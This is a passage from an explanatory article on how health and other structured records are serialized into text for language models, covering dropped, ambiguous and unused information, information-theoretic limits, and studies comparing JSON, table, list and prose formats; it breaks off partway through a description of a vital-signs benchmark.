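# Information lost when structured records are turned into text for language model decisions

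## Structured records and how they become text for a language model

A structured record is data stored in named fields with defined types, such as a row in a table or a patient's entry in a hospital database. Hospitals, lenders, insurers and public agencies keep much of their information about people in this form. Large language models take text as input, so anyone who wants to ask one about a patient or a loan applicant must first convert the record into text. Researchers call this conversion serialization. The serializer is the rule or program that performs the conversion and determines what is left out.

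The model has only the serialized text to work from. If the serializer omits a date or a number's unit, the model answers without it, even though the database held it. Much of the research on this problem comes from medicine, where records are large, heavily coded and full of gaps, but the same conversion happens when a lender puts an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a prompt.

### What a record holds besides its values

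An electronic health record (EHR) is the database in which a health provider stores a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs and visits. Providers exchange these records using a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR data is usually written as JSON, which nests labeled values inside brackets. The major commercial EHR vendors support FHIR, according to *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with patient records. The standard splits a record into units called resources, with one type for test results, another for prescriptions and so on.

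The record of a single test result can include much more than a number. *Resource Observation*, the part of the FHIR specification published by HL7 that covers measurements, lists more than two dozen fields. Only a code for the kind of measurement and a status such as "preliminary" or "final" are required, so a record can omit the value itself.

The code normally comes from a shared vocabulary. In LOINC, the usual one for laboratory tests, 2823-3 means potassium in serum or plasma. The value has a type, which might be a quantity with a unit, a coded term, a yes or no, or free text. One timestamp gives when the value was true of the patient, often the time of the blood draw, and another gives when the result became available to staff, which can be much later. A reference range gives the normal limits, sometimes for a particular age group or sex.

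Other fields link the result to the patient, the visit, the order and the specimen. Another link, called "focus", is for results that are in one person's record but concern something else. HL7's example is a fetus in the mother's record. If the text leaves out the focus field, a normal fetal heart rate of 150 looks like an alarming heart rate for the mother.

Fields can also be empty for different reasons, and HL7's *ValueSet data-absent-reason* lists 15 of them. For example, nobody performed the test, the field does not apply (such as last menstrual period for a male patient), the value exists but is unknown, the patient declined to answer, or privacy rules hide the answer. A missing-value marker is an explicit sign that a value is absent, such as the words "Not measured". Many databases store the same blank, NULL, for all of these cases, and a test that nobody ordered often has no entry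 at all.

### One record in five formats

This example uses an invented patient, a 67-year-old woman. Her creatinine was 168 µmol/L in blood drawn on February 27, 2026, and her potassium was 5.9 mmol/L in blood drawn on March 2. She takes lisinopril 10 mg and spironolactone 25 mg, each once a day. Nobody has ordered a magnesium test. The potassium is high, the creatinine suggests poor kidney function, and both drugs can raise potassium, so a doctor would want to see these facts together.

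As a table row, exported with its column names, the record might look like this:

```
id,age,sex,potassium,k_time,creatinine,cr_time,magnesium,drugs
1042,67,F,5.9,2026-03-02T08:10,168,2026-02-27T07:45,,"lisinopril 10 mg daily; spironolactone 25 mg daily"
```

The row contains the values, the doses and both sampling times, but not the units, which are in the table's documentation. The magnesium field is empty, with no reason given.

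In JSON, simplified from what FHIR would require:

```
{"patient": {"id": 1042, "age": 67, "sex": "F"},
 "labs": [
  {"code": "2823-3", "name": "Potassium", "value": 5.9,
   "unit": "mmol/L", "collected": "2026-03-02T08:10"},
  {"code": "14682-9", "name": "Creatinine", "value": 168,
   "unit": "umol/L", "collected": "2026-02-27T07:45"},
  {"code": "2601-3", "name": "Magnesium", "value": null,
   "absent_reason": "not-performed"}],
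 "drugs": [
  {"name": "Lisinopril", "dose": "10 mg daily"},
  {"name": "Spironolactone", "dose": "25 mg daily"}]}
```

This version keeps everything, including the codes and the reason for the gap. It is also by far the longest.

Markdown tables, which use vertical bars to lay out rows and columns, were the most common format in the research that Fang, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed in *Large Language Models (LLMs) on Tabular Data*.

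```
| Item           | Value | Unit     | Date       |
|----------------|-------|----------|------------|
| Potassium      | 5.9   | mmol/L   | 2026-03-02 |
| Creatinine     | 168   | µmol/L   | 2026-02-27 |
| Magnesium      | -     | -        | -          |
| Lisinopril     | 10    | mg daily | -          |
| Spironolactone | 25    | mg daily | -          |
```

This table keeps the units and dates but omits the time of day and the patient's age and sex. A dash now means either that nobody took the measurement, as with magnesium, or that the table gives no date, as with the drugs.

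A list of field and value pairs is shorter:

```
Age: 67
Sex: F
Potassium (mmol/L): 5.9
Creatinine (µmol/L): 168
lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet
spironolactone 25 MG Oral Tablet
```

*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) used a layout much like this one as its default. The text keeps the units but omits the dates, so it doesn't show that the two results are three days apart. It also omits magnesium entirely.

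The last version is prose:

```
The patient is a 67-year-old woman taking lisinopril and spironolactone.
Her potassium was 5.9 mmol/L on March 2, 2026. Her creatinine, three days
earlier, was 168 µmol/L. Magnesium has not been measured.
```

The sentences explicitly state the interval and the missing test but omit the doses. Researchers often generate such prose from a fixed template. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) uses one template for all records so that only the values vary.

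A serializer can also add information. In a sample timeline from *PORTER* (2026), a paper on models for health records, each laboratory value has its unit, its date and a flag. The patient is one month old, and a creatinine of 38.6 µmol/L is flagged "high", though it would be low or unremarkable in an adult.

Any of the five formats could have included every fact about the invented patient. The omissions came from choices about content, so experiments on format, discussed later, have to hold the content fixed. Text in any format does, however, put the facts in a sequence, whereas the rows and columns of a table mostly have no meaningful order, as Fang and colleagues note.

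### From the database to the prompt

A typical pipeline starts with a query, which limits the data retrieved. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system that answers clinicians' questions about one patient's record. Over 11 months, 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks on it. Users choose how far back to search. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search the whole record and replaced it with a two-year window. Whole-record tasks had cost a median of $1.51 each, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. A two-year search would miss a drug reaction recorded only in 2019.

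The next step is choosing which fields to keep. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, predicted the main diagnosis of hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. Their serializer kept the 20 most recent prescriptions and 25 laboratory tests, abnormal ones first. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, a study of medication lists, removed the visit and prescriber fields. Hegselmann and colleagues kept only the latest entry for each code, which worked better for them than keeping the first. With only the latest entry, a creatinine of 168 produces the same line whether it has been steady for ten years or has doubled in a week.

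The text must also fit in the model's context window, which is the number of tokens the model can take in at once. A token can be a single character or a whole word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives about four characters per token for its Gemini models, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Some patients' records are still too long for that. Pator cites a figure of more than 800,000 lines of JSON for one full FHIR record, which at ten tokens a line would fill the window eight times over.

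Research systems often work with far less. Hegselmann and colleagues cut each record at 8,192 tokens, and Liu and colleagues allowed 3,000 characters. When a prompt was too long, Liu and colleagues' program kept whole sections in a fixed order of priority, starting with the patient's complaint and history and ending with laboratory results. Their clinical notes averaged about 2,000 characters and their structured text 1,139, so a typical patient's prompt was already at the limit.

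Codes also need names. Hegselmann and colleagues looked up each code in the vocabularies that came with their data and wrote extra mapping files where those were not enough. They left out two kinds of code for which they found no useful descriptions, including ICD-O-3, which classifies tumors. They also rounded decimal numbers to two places, which leaves a potassium of 5.9 unchanged but would turn a result of 0.004 into zero.

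The remaining data goes into a template. Ono and Lee (2024), in *Text Serialization and Their Relationship with the Conventional Paradigms*, define serialization as a mapping Φ that takes each row xᵢ of a table and fills a template to produce a text tᵢ. How the template handles blanks matters because doctors order tests for a reason, so the absence of a result can help to predict an outcome, which statisticians call informative missingness. Liu and colleagues' template drops the heading "Laboratory results" if an admission has none. For comparison, they also trained XGBoost, a conventional method built on decision trees, directly on tabular data, and there they kept missing values as explicit blanks so that the method could learn from them.

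The finished text then goes into a prompt with instructions and a question. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the prompt consists of the patient's fields as a list of names and values, the question, the permitted answers and a space for the reply. For the formats that used dashes, Pator had to add a sentence explaining that a dash meant missing data, not an inactive drug.

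Some newer systems retrieve material in several steps instead of preparing a single text for the model. The agents in *PhysicianBench* send their own FHIR requests for laboratory results, prescriptions or notes, and Scout also retrieves material in stages. Each reply from the database is still serialized, but the model now does part of the selecting and can miss a fact by not requesting it.

### Why use text at all

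Some prediction methods for tables never convert numbers into words. One reason to use text instead is that it requires no private training data. CLMBR-T-Base, a model built for health records, was trained on 2.57 million patient records at Stanford. Hegselmann and colleagues compared it with a general language model that had no such training, and the two performed equally well on average across 15 prediction tasks with Stanford patients.

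Text also removes the need for a fixed list of codes. CLMBR-T-Base accepts 26,249 codes. When Hegselmann and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, they could map only 16% of its 50,702 codes to that list. A language model could take the names of all of them as input.

Clinical notes are already text and can share a prompt with the structured data. Combining the two gave a small gain in Liu and colleagues' study. On a score that gave credit for some closely related diagnoses, structured text alone reached 89.3%, notes alone 91.3%, and the two together 91.8%.

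With all the training data available, a conventional model based on counts of codes slightly outscored both the language model and CLMBR-T-Base on the Stanford tasks. The language model also needed almost 22 hours to process the records, compared with six minutes for CLMBR-T-Base. Ono and Lee concluded in 2024 that the pretrained models of the time should not replace conventional methods. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (Wu, Ritter and Xu, 2025) reviews alternatives to serialization, such as images of tables and special table encoders, but most of the benchmarks it collects still use serialized text.

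### How researchers get and score an answer

In zero-shot prompting, the model receives instructions and the record but no solved examples. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of solved examples. A third approach trains a small conventional classifier on an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model computes from the text, instead of using a written answer from the model. Hegselmann and colleagues mainly used this approach, and they also use "few-shot" to describe training the classifier on a few labeled patients.

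Precision and recall suit tasks where the answer is a list. Suppose a patient takes five drugs and the model names four, three of them correctly. Precision is the share of named drugs that are correct, 3/4, and recall is the share of the patient's drugs that the model named, 3/5. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), here 0.67. These scores also depend on what counts as a match. Pator required the exact string, so "metformin 500mg" did not count as "Metformin 500 MG Oral Tablet".

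The usual measure for predicted risks is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the Stanford comparison, both models averaged 0.769 and the count-based model averaged 0.777.

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Log loss does, by averaging −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. A model is well calibrated if its stated risks match actual frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Halving every risk from a well-calibrated model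 would leave its AUROC unchanged but make it poorly calibrated.

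## Three ways information is lost between record and decision

Suppose a model reads a text version of the 67-year-old woman's record and reports no problem with her drugs. This could result from any of three faults, each needing a different repair. The serializer may have left out her potassium, it may have printed the number ambiguously, or the text may have stated the result clearly and the model gave it no weight.

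To state the difference exactly, let R be the record, s the serializer, T = s(R) the text, D the model's decision and Y the outcome, such as whether the patient dies in hospital.

- Dropped information is in R, but nobody can recover it from T, even with the serializer's code and the database's documentation. This happens when two different records produce the same text. The undated list version of the woman's record would have looked the same if both blood samples came from one morning.
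- Ambiguous information is open to two or more readings in T. The creatinine of 168 in the table row is an example, because the model doesn't have the documentation that gives the unit. Ambiguity therefore depends on what the reader knows as well as on the text.
- Unused information is clear in T but does not affect D as it should. Nobody can find it by inspecting the text. It only shows up in how the model's answers change, or fail to change, when the facts do.

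A serializer is reversible if no two possible records produce the same text, so someone who knows its rules could rebuild R from T. For example, a serializer can omit the word "inches" and still be reversible if the database stores every height in inches, but the same omission loses information if some heights are in centimeters.

### A limit on what the text can contain

Information theory measures uncertainty about Y by its entropy, H(Y), which is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has 0. H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows R. The mutual information is the difference, I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

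The data processing inequality says that converting a record R to text T cannot increase the information it contains about the outcome Y, or I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;R). Lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, give a short proof. Because T comes from R, someone who has R learns nothing more about Y from T, so H(Y | R) = H(Y | R, T). Removing R cannot reduce the uncertainty about Y, so H(Y | R, T) ≤ H(Y | T). Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives the inequality.

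The two sides are equal when T is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything in R that bears on Y. A serializer can therefore discard a great deal without losing relevant information. What it can safely discard depends on the question. For example, a bed number has little to do with whether a patient has celiac disease, but it could matter a lot to someone tracing an infection through a ward.

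The same argument covers the later steps, so I(Y;D) ≤ I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;R). *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses it to separate context the model never received from information the model loses while encoding its input or producing an answer. Only the missing context corresponds to dropped information, because the other losses happen after the model has the text. The bound assumes that the model has no other access to the patient's data, which is not true of an agent that can query the database again.

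*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) derives a limit on accuracy from the same starting point. For a question whose answer is in the record, η is the uncertainty about that answer, in bits, that remains after reading the text. By the simplest form of Fano's inequality, a standard result, any model choosing among k possible answers is wrong with probability at least (η − 1)/log₂ k. If the text omits which of eight equally likely wards a sample came from, η is 3 bits and the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 67%. The true minimum is 87.5%, so this form of the bound is loose. A better model doesn't lower the bound, because it depends only on η and k.

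One objection is that a hospital can put the whole record in the prompt. The paper replies that the model learned from prose, so what it learned still suits prose better than tables. That may be right, but it is a claim about information the model receives and doesn't use, and neither inequality supports it.

### Information in a test that nobody ordered

Doctors often measure blood lactate when they suspect sepsis. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, doctors ordered the test for 200, of whom 60 died. They did not order it for the other 800, of whom 40 died.

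Overall, 10% of patients died, so H(Y) is 0.469 bits. The death rate was 30% among tested patients, for an entropy of 0.881 bits, and 5% among untested patients, for an entropy of 0.286 bits. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405 bits. Knowing whether a doctor ordered the test, without knowing the result, therefore gives 0.469 − 0.405 = 0.064 bits of information about death, or about 14% of the initial uncertainty.

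If the serializer never prints lactate, it drops this information, unless other fields happen to contain it. It could instead print a lactate line only for the tested patients, which *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) calls implicit serialization. This drops nothing, because the absence of the line identifies the 800 untested patients. But the reader has to know that a lactate line could have appeared. Otherwise, the text for these patients looks the same as text from a serializer that never prints lactate.

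A reader who knows the template can lower the risk estimate to 5% when the line is absent, but one who doesn't has no reason to move from 10%. If the second reader still raises the estimate to 30% on seeing a lactate result, the average log loss is 0.425 bits. This is 0.044 bits better than predicting 10% for every patient, and the remaining 0.020 bits of possible improvement are lost on the 800 patients with no line. Explicit serialization removes the ambiguity by printing a missing-value marker, though in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments this alone made almost no difference on average.

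Kobayashi and colleagues call missingness informative only if it still helps to predict Y after accounting for the observed values. Suppose doctors ordered lactate for exactly those patients whose systolic blood pressure was below 90, and the text includes blood pressure. Knowing that lactate is missing then doesn't improve the prediction. Kobayashi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that testing does not itself affect the outcome.

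A gain in bits doesn't guarantee a better decision. Suppose close monitoring costs 1 unit per patient and avoids a loss of 5 units for each patient who would otherwise die. Monitoring is then worthwhile above a 20% risk of death. A hospital that knows who had the lactate test monitors those 200 patients and loses 5 units for each of the 40 deaths among the rest, for a total cost of 200 + 40 × 5 = 400. A hospital that doesn't know assigns every patient a 10% risk, monitors nobody and loses 100 × 5 = 500. If the loss per death is 3 units, the threshold rises to 33%, so neither hospital monitors anyone and the lactate information has no value for this decision.

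The statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that discarding or blurring information can never lower the best achievable expected loss, whatever the loss function. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) extends the result to decision makers whose strategies are restricted in which actions can follow from which underlying states. A limit on what a reader can work out from a given text is a different kind of restriction.

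### Why a reversible text can still lead to a worse decision

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with encryption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any outcome, because unlimited computing power could turn either into the other. But a person or a language model can predict far more from the plain text.

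They therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to apply. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves when it receives X. Usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the predictor receives no input. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the input can increase it. For encrypted messages X and a decryption program t, I_V(t(X) → Y) is greater than I_V(X → Y), which is close to zero.

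Health records contain milder cases. The two sampling times in the woman's record could appear as 1772439000 and 1772178300, because many computers store times as seconds since the start of 1970. The difference is 260,700 seconds, or three days and 25 minutes. The text still contains both times, but a model that doesn't do the arithmetic can't use the interval. Similarly, only a reader who knows the LOINC code can recognize "2823-3: 5.9" as a potassium result.

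A serializer can do some of this work in advance by naming the code, computing the interval or flagging a result as high. If these additions are derived from the record, they don't increase the mutual information. They only make existing information more usable, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes for features in general.

Usable information can't be negative on average, because Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore their input, but it can be negative for a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative value as a sign that the model does better when it ignores the input. A deployed model is one fixed predictor, not the best of a set, so a confusing text could make its predictions worse than no text would, even on average.

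### A sample text, line by line

Hegselmann and colleagues print an example of their serialized text, which describes a woman and includes the question of whether she will stay in the hospital for more than seven days. The example has several kinds of defects.

Her weight is 1,801 ounces, or 51.1 kg. A line near the end reads "Body height: 70", with no unit. The unit is probably inches, since 70 cm is the height of a baby and Hegselmann and colleagues list height in inches elsewhere. Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters, so hers should be 51.1/1.778², or about 16.2, but the text gives 18.7. The normal range in their table starts at 18.5, so she would be underweight at 16.2 but normal at 18.7.

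The lines may come from different days. If she was 70 inches tall and had a BMI of 18.7 at an earlier visit, she weighed about 59 kg then and has since lost 8 kg, which would worry a doctor. But the text also gives a body surface area of 1.47, presumably in square meters. By the usual formulas, a woman with that surface area and BMI is about 160 cm tall and weighs 48 kg. If so, the height line is wrong and she has gained 3 kg. Someone may also have altered the example for privacy. With dates, a reader could at least check which measurements belong together.

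Each event in the original database has a start time, an end time, a code, a value, a unit, a visit number and a source table, but the list keeps only the code's description, the value and the unit. The order of the lines may still indicate the order of events. The last line is "Birth", which suggests that the list runs from newest to oldest and that the height is an old measurement. A reader would have to know that the list is sorted this way to use the order, and even then couldn't tell whether two events were an hour or ten years apart.

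Four blood tests, for glucose, creatinine, sodium and red cells, have no value. The serializer prints a value when there is one, so the latest entry for each test had none. The result might be pending, the test might have failed, or the number might never have reached the research database. If an earlier glucose entry had a number, the empty latest entry would displace it.

| Line in the sample | Defect | Kind of loss |
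|---|---|---|
| "Glucose", no value | Several possible reasons for the gap | Ambiguous; any earlier value is dropped |
| "Body height: 70" | No unit | Ambiguous, but easy to guess |
| BMI 18.7, with a weight and height that give 16.2 | No dates to explain the conflict | Dropped |
| "quetiapine 50 MG Oral Tablet" | No start or end date, so she may have stopped taking it | Dropped |
| "Chest x-ray" | No link to either of the two hospital visits listed | Dropped |
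| "Hematocrit […] (%): 24" | None; the value is clear and low | Unused, if the model's answer ignores it |

### How each step of serialization loses information

Selection can drop information by accident as well as on purpose. Hegselmann and colleagues also tested a Markdown version that kept the last three values of 24 common measurements, removed implausible ones and added default units. It accepts creatinine values from 0.1 to 10 mg/dL, so if the invented patient's 168 µmol/L reached the filter unconverted, the filter would delete it. A glucose of 12 mmol/L, which is high, would pass the filter and come out as 12 mg/dL, labeled "low". Default units are correct only if the source always uses them. Stanford's data may contain no entries in other units, but a hospital that copied the method might have some.

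Truncation drops the end of the text, or whichever part the program cuts. If nothing marks the cut, a missing lactate line could mean either that the test wasn't ordered or that the prompt was full. Hegselmann and colleagues note that JSON, XML and YAML need different amounts of punctuation and labeling, so the choice of format affects how much clinical data fits within a token limit.

Rounding to two decimal places merges 0.006 and 0.014 into 0.01. This matters only if the decision depends on the difference between them, as it would with a cutoff of 0.01.

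Tokenization, by contrast, normally drops nothing. A model's tokenizer might split "1801" into "180" and "1", but joining the tokens restores the number. Any harm comes from the model handling the pieces badly, which is a case of unused information. Sivarajkumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records*, argue that turning numbers and time series into text tokens can degrade precision and temporal context. They built a model that encodes the structured data directly, and it predicted heart failure with an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.779 for the best of three earlier models. But none of those three reads records as ordinary text, so the comparison doesn't show that tokenization caused the difference.

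Flattening turns linked tables into a single sequence. In the sample text, it removed the visit numbers, which linked tests to visits. Flattening can also repeat a result, and a reader could take the repeats for separate tests. For example, if a program joins a patient's two laboratory results with her two drugs in a single table, the table has four rows and each result appears twice.

Nested structure can be lost for a similar reason. "Two plus three times four" is 20 or 14, depending on where the brackets were. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) studies expressions of this kind by having one language model describe them in words and another rebuild them from the description. A program then checks whether the rebuilt expression is equivalent to the original. Testing every pairing of models distinguishes errors in describing from errors in rebuilding. According to the paper, no reader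 can restore the structure if the description leaves it ambiguous. Most serializers for health records are fixed programs, so their rules could at least be documented and given to the model.

### What the theory leaves open

None of these results shows how often real models fail. The data processing inequality sets an upper bound on how much information survives processing, and the bound is the same for a model that uses every missing lactate value correctly and one that never does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that the inequality is "not a method-selection theorem", because two systems can satisfy the same bound and differ greatly in what they can do with the data.

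Kobayashi and colleagues get closer to practice by splitting a model's expected error into the error that would remain with the best possible prompt and the extra error from the prompt in use, including its serialization. A better serializer can reduce only the second part. Their formula for that part is exact only in special cases, since it averages over the best predictor's probabilities instead of the true ones. Because nobody knows the best possible prompt, researchers compare the log loss of one prompt with that of another.

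Usable information also has to be estimated from data. Xu and colleagues prove that, for simple families of predictors, the estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so quadrupling the number of patients roughly halves the error. The estimate requires recorded outcomes and applies to patients like those in the sample. A hospital with different testing habits would need its own estimate of how informative it is that a lactate test was not ordered.

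## Experiments that change the format and keep the content

### How a format comparison works

The most direct way to study format is to write the same records as text in several formats and ask a model the same questions about each version. If every version states the same facts equally clearly, any difference in accuracy must come from how well the model uses the text, not from dropped or ambiguous information.

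Each patient's record appears in every format, so researchers can compare scores patient by patient. A common test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the gains and losses balance. Comparing scores within patients usually detects smaller effects than comparing two separate groups, because a complicated record tends to be difficult in every format.

A model can have the same average accuracy with two formats but get different records right. Suppose it answers correctly for patients 1 to 90 out of 100 when it reads JSON, and for patients 11 to 100 when it reads prose. Its accuracy is 90% with both formats, but for 20 patients the format determines whether it is right. Most of the studies below report only averages.

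The comparison also fails if anything besides the format changes. One version might sort the entries, label a value "high" or reach the length limit before the end of the record. All three medical studies below have some problem of this kind, though in places their results limit how large its effect could be.

### General tables

*TabLLM*, which Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues released in 2022, was an early test. They wrote rows from nine public datasets in nine ways for T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. With no labeled examples, the simplest prose template, which used sentences like "The age is 42", did better than a plain list. Its AUROC ranged from 0.53 for predicting credit risk to 0.84 for predicting high income. The advantage over the list disappeared once the researchers trained the model on eight labeled examples. Some of the nine versions changed the content as well as the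 format, for example by leaving out the column names.

In *Table Meets LLM* (2024), Sui, Zhou and colleagues tested simple skills, such as finding a cell or counting the rows of a table. The best input combined an HTML table with an explanation of the format and reached 65.43% accuracy across seven tasks. In *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues used ten datasets of harder questions about tables. No format was consistently best, and even strong models gave unstable results when the format changed. They recommend testing each model in several formats, which can improve a score's reliability as much as adding test questions.

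Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, compared changes in format with other changes to the prompt. Their benchmark, TabLens, contains 99 datasets for yes-or-no predictions, and they used 32 to compare five layouts. Three were a list such as "age = 39, education = Bachelor", a Markdown table and an HTML table. The other two were the list and the Markdown table with the column names replaced by placeholders such as x₁ and x₂. For each dataset, they ranked the layouts from 1 (best) to 5 by AUROC when the model was given no labeled examples.

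| Layout | Mean rank, GPT-4o-mini | Mean rank, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown table | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| HTML table | 2.62 | 2.38 |
| List | 2.75 | 2.56 |
| List, names hidden | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| Markdown table, names hidden | 3.81 | 3.31 |

Hiding the names removes content, so only the first three rows compare formats. Among those three, the best and worst mean ranks differ by little more than half a place for either model. Markdown is the best of the three for GPT-4o-mini but the worst for Qwen3-14B.

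Grushina and colleagues report that the differences in AUROC between formats, whose size ranks don't show, were smaller than the effect of telling the model what the data meant, so they call format a secondary factor. On 24 of the datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.625 with placeholder column names and a neutral instruction, 0.682 with the real names, and 0.728 with the real names and a description of the task. Qwen3-14B gained 0.137 in total. With 64 labeled examples in the prompt, the gain from names and description shrank to about 0.03 for both models, presumably because the examples supplied some of the same information.

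The study's scoring could hide a serious effect of format. It replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, on the grounds that a user could reverse the predictions. If one layout led a model to rank risky borrowers as safe, with an AUROC of 0.40, the study would record 0.60. A lender with no labeled outcomes wouldn't know to reverse the predictions.

### Medication lists in four formats

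Pator asked a model to list the names of all of a patient's active drugs. This is part of medication reconciliation, the check of a patient's drug list meant to catch errors at admission, transfer or discharge. The 200 patients came from Synthea, a program that simulates realistic medical histories in FHIR. They were 40 to 75 years old and had 1 to 16 active drugs, with a median of 5. Synthea creates a new entry for every refill, so a few drugs can produce hundreds of entries, each with a status such as "active" or "completed".

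The four formats were:

- indented JSON, close to the original FHIR
- a Markdown table in date order
- a narrative with one plain-English sentence per entry
- a timeline with one line per entry, oldest first, giving the date, status, drug and dose

Pator ran five open models on every patient in every format, for a total of 4,000 runs. One of them, BioMistral-7B, scored zero throughout because it mostly produced garbled text or repeated the prompt. The mean F1 scores of the other four were:

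| Model | JSON | Markdown table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

Mistral-7B scored 0.19 higher with the narrative than with JSON (p < 10⁻¹⁰ after correction for multiple tests). Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.03 higher (p = 0.011). The differences for Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B were not significant.

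Pator recommends narrative for models of up to 8 billion parameters and JSON for those of 70 billion or more, but the evidence for recommending JSON is weak. With the narrative, Llama-3.3-70B fell short of a perfect score only because three replies were so badly formatted that the scoring program couldn't read them and counted them as zero. The other 197 lists were perfect. With JSON, the model returned 196 perfect lists and four imperfect ones.

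Unreadable replies matter even more for Phi-3.5-mini, which produced 33 of them with JSON and 7 with the narrative. Without them, its mean F1 would be about 0.76 for JSON and 0.73 for the narrative, which would put JSON ahead instead of behind. The comparison isn't exact, because the 33 patients may have been harder than average. The unreadable replies may come from how the model writes its answer and not from how it reads the record, though a hospital can't use them either way.

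Scoring also explains part of Llama-3.3-70B's drop to 0.874 on the timeline. In the timeline, a code follows each drug name, as in "Simvastatin 20 MG Oral Tablet (RxNorm: 312961)". The prompt asked for names exactly as they appeared in the data, but the answer key had the names without the codes. A model that copied the code as part of the name got both a false positive and a false negative for a correct drug. Pator found that such variants made up most of the model's 73 false positives on the timeline. The model left out the codes when it read the narrative, which has them in the same position. Pator suggests that reasoning about time is difficult in the timeline format, but the model doesn't have to reason about time because every line states whether the drug is active.

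#### Omissions and inventions

The models left out active drugs more often than they listed wrong ones. Mean precision was higher than mean recall in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and format. The two were equal in the other five, including four BioMistral combinations where both were zero. With JSON, Mistral-7B had a precision of 0.889 and a recall of 0.668. It missed hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure drug, in 34 of the 53 patients who were taking it.

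Recall also depended on the number of active drugs. Mistral-7B's recall fell from 0.96 in patients with one active drug to 0.24 in patients with 11, while Llama-3.3-70B's stayed close to perfect up to 16 drugs. The length of the patient's history made no difference. Pator concludes that the smaller models have trouble writing out a long list, not reading a long record. If so, changing the input format can't fully solve the problem.

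#### Whether the four texts had the same content

The serializer put the active drugs first in the narrative, under the heading "Currently active medications", and the old ones in a separate section. The question was which drugs were active, so the model only had to copy the first section.

The table and the timeline help show how much sorting mattered, because neither sorts the drugs by status. Mistral-7B scored 0.875 with the table, so it got 15 of its 19 points of improvement over JSON without sorting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table and timeline were less than 0.01 better than JSON, and most of its small gain appeared only with the sorted narrative, so sorting could account for most of the effect in that model. A narrative in date order would separate the effects of prose and sorting, but Pator didn't test one.

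The JSON version was also the only one with a length limit. Pator kept at most 100 entries, first all the active drugs and then the most recent inactive ones. The limit can't have removed a correct answer, and it may have helped the model by removing distractions.

Even with the limit, the JSON prompts for 13 patients were longer than the 32,000 tokens that Mistral-7B was built to handle. If the model scored zero on all 13 and would otherwise have scored perfectly on them, the excess length would explain 0.065 of its 0.19 disadvantage with JSON, so at least 0.125 is not explained by excess length.

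### Vital signs as data, sentences and notes

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* introduces ClinicNumRobBench, a set of numerical questions about vital signs. The researchers chose 200 patients from the emergency department records in MIMIC-IV, with 1 to 50 sets of measurements each. Each set contains the time, temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure and pain score.

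The researchers wrote each patient's measurements in three ways. The first was a JSON-like list of fields and values, and the second repeated a fixed sentence template for every set of measurements. The third used wording from real patient notes. GPT-4.1-mini found the vital signs in the notes, and the researchers cut out the shortest passage that contained all of them, then replaced the numbers with those of their own patients. This produced 2,300 note-style templates with varied wording.

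The questions are of four types:

- Lookup: what was the heart rate at a given time?
- Arithmetic: what was the mean arterial pressure, which combines the two blood pressure values?
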